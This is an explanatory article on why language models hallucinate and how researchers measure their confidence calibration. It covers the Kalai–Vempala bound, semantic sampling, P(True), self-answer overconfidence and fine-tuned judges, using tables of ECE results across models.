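Pretraining tends to make a model's predictions of text calibrated. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that for some kinds of fact, this calibration leads even a well-trained base model to hallucinate, which means writing plausible but false statements.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them give a birthday that appears only once. The Good-Turing estimate, from statistics, uses the share of items that appear exactly once to predict how often the next item will be new. About 20 percent of further birthday statements should therefore be absent from the training text. A model that predicts such text well has to give new birthday statements about 20 percent of its probability. But the training text doesn't show which new statements are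 true, and each person has 364 wrong dates, so nearly all the new birthdays the model writes will be false.

Their theorem makes this precise:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

It holds with high probability under these assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so the training text gives no clue about the ones it leaves out.
- Each document contains at most one such fact, and the training text has no false ones.
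- There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts.
- After training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in further text.

Kalai and Vempala show that the last assumption, equal expected frequencies, can be relaxed, but one of the small terms then grows with the number of training documents. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this makes the bound vacuous once the corpus is large enough.

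Calibration here compares how often the model generates certain statements with how often they occur in text. Kalai and Vempala note that OpenAI's chart of GPT-4's letter probabilities shows a different kind of calibration. Their theorem therefore doesn't follow from calibrated letter probabilities, though pretraining with log loss could plausibly produce both kinds of calibration.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the argument to other errors by linking writing to a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. Let V be the set of true statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. The classification test draws half its items from the training text, which contains only true statements, and half at random from E. To use a language model as the classifier, we call a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

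share of false output ≥ 2 × classification error − |V| / |E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the model and the training text in the total probability of statements above the threshold. Log loss tends to make it small. The proof adds up the false statements on each side of the threshold:

1. Every false statement above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|. If a tenth of all false statements are above it, they make up at least a tenth of the model's output.
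2. The model's total probability below the threshold is at least that of the training text minus δ. True statements account for at most |V| / |E| of it, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest belongs to false statements.
3. The classifier's mistakes are the false statements above the threshold and the true ones below it. Each kind makes up half of the test, so the two error rates add up to twice the classification error.

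A version of the inequality for questions applies to birthdays. Each question has two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10 percent of the test items and δ is zero, at least 19.5 percent of its answers are false. A four-option question has three wrong answers, which raises the middle term to one third and makes the inequality much weaker. The paper has a separate theorem for multiple choice, but calibration doesn't appear in it.

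Neither paper claims that hallucination is unavoidable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" avoids it, but predicts ordinary text poorly, so its δ is large. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reviews ten popular benchmarks, and nine of them give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Under that scoring, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

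The argument also doesn't explain every false answer. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent references, since a publication usually appears in many places, yet models are notorious for it. Such errors need another explanation, such as the model being too limited to store everything in its training data.

A model that must sometimes write false statements may still assign them low probabilities. If it has no information about someone's birthday and the format is fixed, it should give each date a probability of about 1/365, and anyone who could see that number would know the answer was a guess. When the model chooses its own words, a low probability could mean that it is guessing or only that it has picked an unusual wording, as in the answer about Washington with a probability of 0.05. To tell these apart, researchers group sampled answers by meaning or use P(True),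 the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being true.

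## When confidence in open answers is calibrated after all

The probability of a sentence covers only that wording of an answer, whereas an option letter stands for the answer however it is phrased. To measure a model's confidence in an open answer regardless of wording, researchers can build a short list of answers from the model's own output or turn each open answer into a true-or-false question.

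### Building a list from samples

Researchers measure a model's semantic confidence by asking it the same question many times, grouping the answers by meaning and taking the share of answers in the largest group. Suppose a model answers "In which city was the novelist Stephen King born?" 50 times, in full sentences. The right answer is Portland, Maine.

| City named | Answers |
|---|---|
| Portland, Maine | 28 |
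| Portland, with no state | 4 |
| Portland, Oregon | 3 |
| Bangor, Maine | 15 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. The researchers sample the 50 answers at a temperature of 1, because a lower one would inflate the share of the most common answer.
2. A second model reduces each sentence to a short answer. "He was born in Portland, Maine" and "Stephen King's birthplace is Portland, Maine" now look the same.
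3. The second model compares the short answers and groups those with the same meaning. If it puts the four answers without a state in the Maine group, that group has 32 answers, and the semantic confidence is 32/50 = 0.64.
4. The researchers grade the largest group's answer. After doing this for many questions, they compare confidence with accuracy as they would for letters.

The grouping model can wrongly treat "Portland" and "Portland, Maine" as different answers, which lowers confidence to 0.56, or wrongly merge "Portland, Maine" with "Portland, Oregon", which raises it to 0.70. The second mistake is quite likely when the model is given the instructions from Nakkiran and colleagues, who had it shorten "Seattle, Washington" to "Seattle". Merging can also affect grading, because "Portland, Oregon" would then count as right.

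Even with perfect grouping, the share is only an estimate. A confidence of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.07 with 50 samples and about 0.15 with 10.

### Base models that answer directly

Nakkiran and colleagues applied this method in more than 650 tests of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions without options:

- GSM8K, the arithmetic word problems.
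- OpenMathInstruct, which consists mainly of competition-level mathematics.
- TriviaQA.
- SimpleQA, whose makers chose factual questions that were hard for GPT-4o.

They took up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 answers to each question, with five solved examples in the prompt. The examples gave their answers as a word or phrase, as a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, as written reasoning followed by an answer. They varied the structure of the example sentences so that the models would phrase the same answer in different ways.

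Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a full sentence. Accuracy had no visible relationship with calibration error, so easy questions don't explain the result. A model can word a sentence in many more ways than a phrase, so the similar results for the two are the most direct evidence that grouping works.

Many post-trained models were overconfident in their open answers, as they are with option letters. The researchers compared the Mistral 7B base model with a version that had supervised fine-tuning and a version that had also gone through DPO. Only the DPO version was badly miscalibrated. This is the Zephyr pipeline, in which confidence in option letters also rose sharply with DPO.

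Some of the most extreme errors may instead have occurred because the software failed to extract the models' real answers. On OpenMathInstruct, each of the six post-trained Qwen3 models had a calibration error of at least 0.88 in one answer style. An error that large means a model gave nearly the same answer every time and was almost always graded wrong. But models that don't know the answer to a hard problem usually give varied wrong answers.

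### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

Models were no longer well calibrated on either set of mathematics questions when they reasoned in writing. Base models became underconfident, while post-trained models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder set.

The underconfidence comes from grading only the most common answer. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to the right answer 60 percent of the time, and its mistakes are scattered over many different numbers. Among 50 samples, the right answer will almost always be the most common one, so accuracy is close to 100 percent while confidence is only 60 percent. But if someone reads just one of the 50 answers, 60 percent is exactly the chance that it is right.

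This also explains why sampling and letter probabilities err in opposite directions after the model reasons. A letter's probability is measured after a single chain of reasoning, but each of the 50 samples comes from a separate chain, so disagreement among them reflects the chance that the model would reason differently.

### Testing whether a model can predict its own answers

According to the theory behind these experiments, pretraining can calibrate a model's grouped answers only if the model can predict in advance how likely it is to give each one. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K in 15 combinations, pairing each of five Qwen2.5 base models with all three answer styles.

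For each combination, they added a small set of trainable parameters to the model and trained them to produce its short answer immediately. The training data were the answers that the model had given, right or wrong. In the reasoning style, the adapted model had to predict where its reasoning would lead without writing it out. On 2,000 questions that they had kept out of training, the researchers measured

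gap = average of −ln Q(answer | question) − H

Here Q is the probability that the adapted model gives to one of the original model's answers, and H is the entropy of those answers, a measure of how varied they are. If the original model answers 72 in 80 percent of samples and 68 in the rest, H is 0.50. An adapted model that gives each number a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, so the gap is 0.19. The gap would be zero if the adapted model gave 72 a probability of 0.8 and 68 a probability of 0.2.

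Combinations with small gaps also had small calibration errors. The large gaps and errors came from models that reasoned and from the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. This test doesn't use the correct answers, so it could indicate whether a model is likely to be calibrated before anyone has an answer key.

The evidence is modest, with only 15 points from one model family and one set of questions. Much of the pattern comes from the reasoning cases, which could differ from the others for some unrelated reason. The smallest model is therefore more interesting, since it was poorly calibrated when it answered in full sentences without any reasoning.

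### What carries over from letters

These results show that the calibration base models have on option letters can carry over to open answers. It holds for the probability of a group of answers with the same meaning, not for the probability of any one wording.

Calibration carries over to open answers, but the theory predicts it only for the largest group of answers. If a user receives "Bangor" from a smaller group, that group's share of 0.30 may be a poor estimate of the chance that Bangor is right. The questions also need to resemble the pretraining text, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect exceptions such as TruthfulQA, because its questions involve common misconceptions.

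### Commercial models

Sampling needs only the text of the answers, so it works even when a company doesn't release token probabilities. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used it to test five commercial models. They called their measure Sem-ECE and used GPT-5.4 to group the answers.

Wang and colleagues first corrected for a bias in the usual calculation. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one will usually be ahead by chance in 50 samples, and the more common answer's share will average about 0.56 instead of 0.50. To avoid this, they chose the most common answer in half of the samples and measured its share in the other half, then averaged the results over ten random splits.

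The correction is also biased, because half of the samples may favor an answer that is really the model's second choice, and that answer's share in the other half will then tend to be too low. Wang and colleagues prove that both methods approach the same value as the number of samples grows. They also show that when a model is overconfident and its top two answers are fairly close, the corrected method can have a lower ECE even though its estimate is further from that value.

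The table shows the ECE of the models' stated confidence and of their corrected semantic confidence on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, semantic | HLE accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.179 | 10.1% | 0.680 | 0.452 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.345 | 20.5% | 0.456 | 0.440 |
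| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.172 | 15.1% | 0.792 | 0.523 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.349 | 6.9% | 0.732 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.512 | 5.3% | 0.814 | 0.675 |

Across all three question sets, including PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, semantic confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of 15 cases. But its ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.67, so none of the models was close to calibrated. Correcting for the sampling bias reduced the ECE by at most 0.02. Most of the error came from models repeating the same wrong answer. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average semantic confidence of 0.835 before the correction, but was right less than half the time.

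The comparison may also be somewhat biased against stated confidence. When the software couldn't find a percentage in a response, the researchers recorded the confidence as 100 percent, which raises the measured error of an overconfident model.

### Long scientific answers

Müller and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about sampling. They compared four measures of confidence on the same responses and concluded that only agreement among final answers was well calibrated. They tested 12 open-weight, post-trained models on science and mathematics, sampling ten responses per prompt for a total of 685,000. The models reasoned at length, and their responses to GPQA averaged about 2,400 tokens.

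The other three failed in different ways:

- Stated confidence was mostly one of a few high numbers.
- P(True) was often close to 1 whether or not the answer was right.
- A method that multiplies confidence over all the tokens gave values near zero. If each of 1,000 tokens has a confidence of 0.99, the product is about 0.00004.

This result and the finding that reasoning breaks calibration can both be true, because Müller and colleagues' main summary is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which doesn't measure the gap between the two. If accuracy were 30 points below confidence in every bin, the correlation would still be perfect. A high correlation shows that answers with more agreement are more often right, even if the model is overconfident or underconfident overall.

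The test also contains fewer open answers than its size suggests. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, so the researchers measured agreement on a choice between two verdicts. Only the arithmetic and calculation problems in GSM8K, SVAMP and SciBench required the models to produce their own answers.

### Asking whether an answer is true

P(True) is the other way to restore a closed answer set. The model first writes an answer, and the researcher then puts that answer in a new prompt. For the question about Stephen King, the prompt might be:

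```
Question: In which city was the novelist Stephen King born?
Possible answers:
Portland, Maine
Bangor, Maine
Portland, Maine
Proposed answer: Bangor, Maine
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The answer's wording is now part of the prompt, so probability is no longer split among different wordings. Several answers can also be true, so questions with more than one right answer don't cause the problem they cause for agreement.

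Kadavath and colleagues tried this with base models on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, word problems and programming. The models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from other sources, because their own tended to look plausible to them. They were not very well calibrated without examples but became well calibrated with them. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC, possibly because the examples show how often a proposed answer is right, which helps the model set its overall confidence but doesn't help it tell good answers from bad ones.

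Listing some of the model's other answers, as in the prompt above, improved its judgments further. With this method and 20 examples, the 52-billion-parameter model could separate right answers from wrong ones, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were more accurate than its answers overall. Larger models were better at judging their own answers.

### Overconfidence in a model's own responses

Kadavath and colleagues noted that their base models had no way to tell their own text from anyone else's. Chat models can tell, because the conversation format marks who wrote each message. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested whether these labels affect confidence. The researchers showed six chat models an MMLU question and one of its options, either as the model's own earlier response or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the option was to be correct.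 They did this for all four options, so most of the responses attributed to the model were answers it might never have given.

With P(True), confidence was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference was 18 points when the models stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Only one option per question is correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100 percent. Across the three methods, they totaled 198 to 315 percent for the models' own answers and 135 to 243 percent for the user's.

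The table gives the ECE of P(True) for the base and chat versions of each model, and how much the chat version's ECE fell when the answer came from the user.

| Model | Base | Chat | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.072 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.045 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.252 |
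| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.126 |

The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it. This requires nothing extra and brings some models' calibration close to that of their base versions. But it leaves most of the damage in the Gemma models and barely helps the smaller Qwen model.

The same thing happened on MMLU without options, though the effect on P(True) was smaller, at 7.5 points in confidence and 0.063 in ECE. On ordinary MMLU, GPT-5.2's ECE was also 0.077 higher for its own answers. The researchers suggest that a model gives its own answer high confidence because it would not have given that answer otherwise. Chat models may also have learned from their training conversations that the assistant's answers are usually right. Some of the effect on stated percentages could come from the wording, since one prompt used "your answer" and the other "the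 answer".

Moving the answer mostly makes the model less confident, which helps calibrate any overconfident model. In the experiments, confidence in right and wrong answers overlapped heavily under either format, so the change may do little to help identify wrong answers.

### Training a model to judge answers

An earlier approach was to train the judgment directly. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that prompting alone isn't enough for good calibration. They fine-tuned models on answers graded as right or wrong, then tested them on MMLU, including a version without options. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to outperform the untrained methods they compared.

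The trained models could also estimate confidence in other models' answers. This makes the method more useful, but it suggests that much of what the models learned was how to recognize doubtful answers from any source, rather than something about their own knowledge.

### Choosing a method

Sampling takes by far the most computation of these methods. Wang and colleagues needed about 215,000 answers from each model for SimpleQA alone, before grouping them. Models that reason at length require even more computation. P(True) needs only one answer and one more pass through the model, unless the researcher also includes other samples in the prompt. But it requires access to token probabilities, and fine-tuning requires graded answers and usually access to the model's parameters.

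For a base model that answers directly, the evidence of calibration is strongest for semantic confidence, which needs no graded answers beyond the few solved examples in the prompt. P(True) with examples is an alternative that takes less compute. For post-trained models, neither method is reliably calibrated, and a fine-tuned judge is more promising if its training questions resemble the ones it will be used on.

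Most of these studies focus on calibration, so there is less evidence on discrimination. In Müller and colleagues' tests of post-trained models, agreement among samples rose with accuracy, while P(True) was too often close to 1 to be much use. But agreement can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. P(True) could detect one if the model rates its repeated answer as wrong, but a chat model that tends to rate its own responses as correct is less likely to do so.
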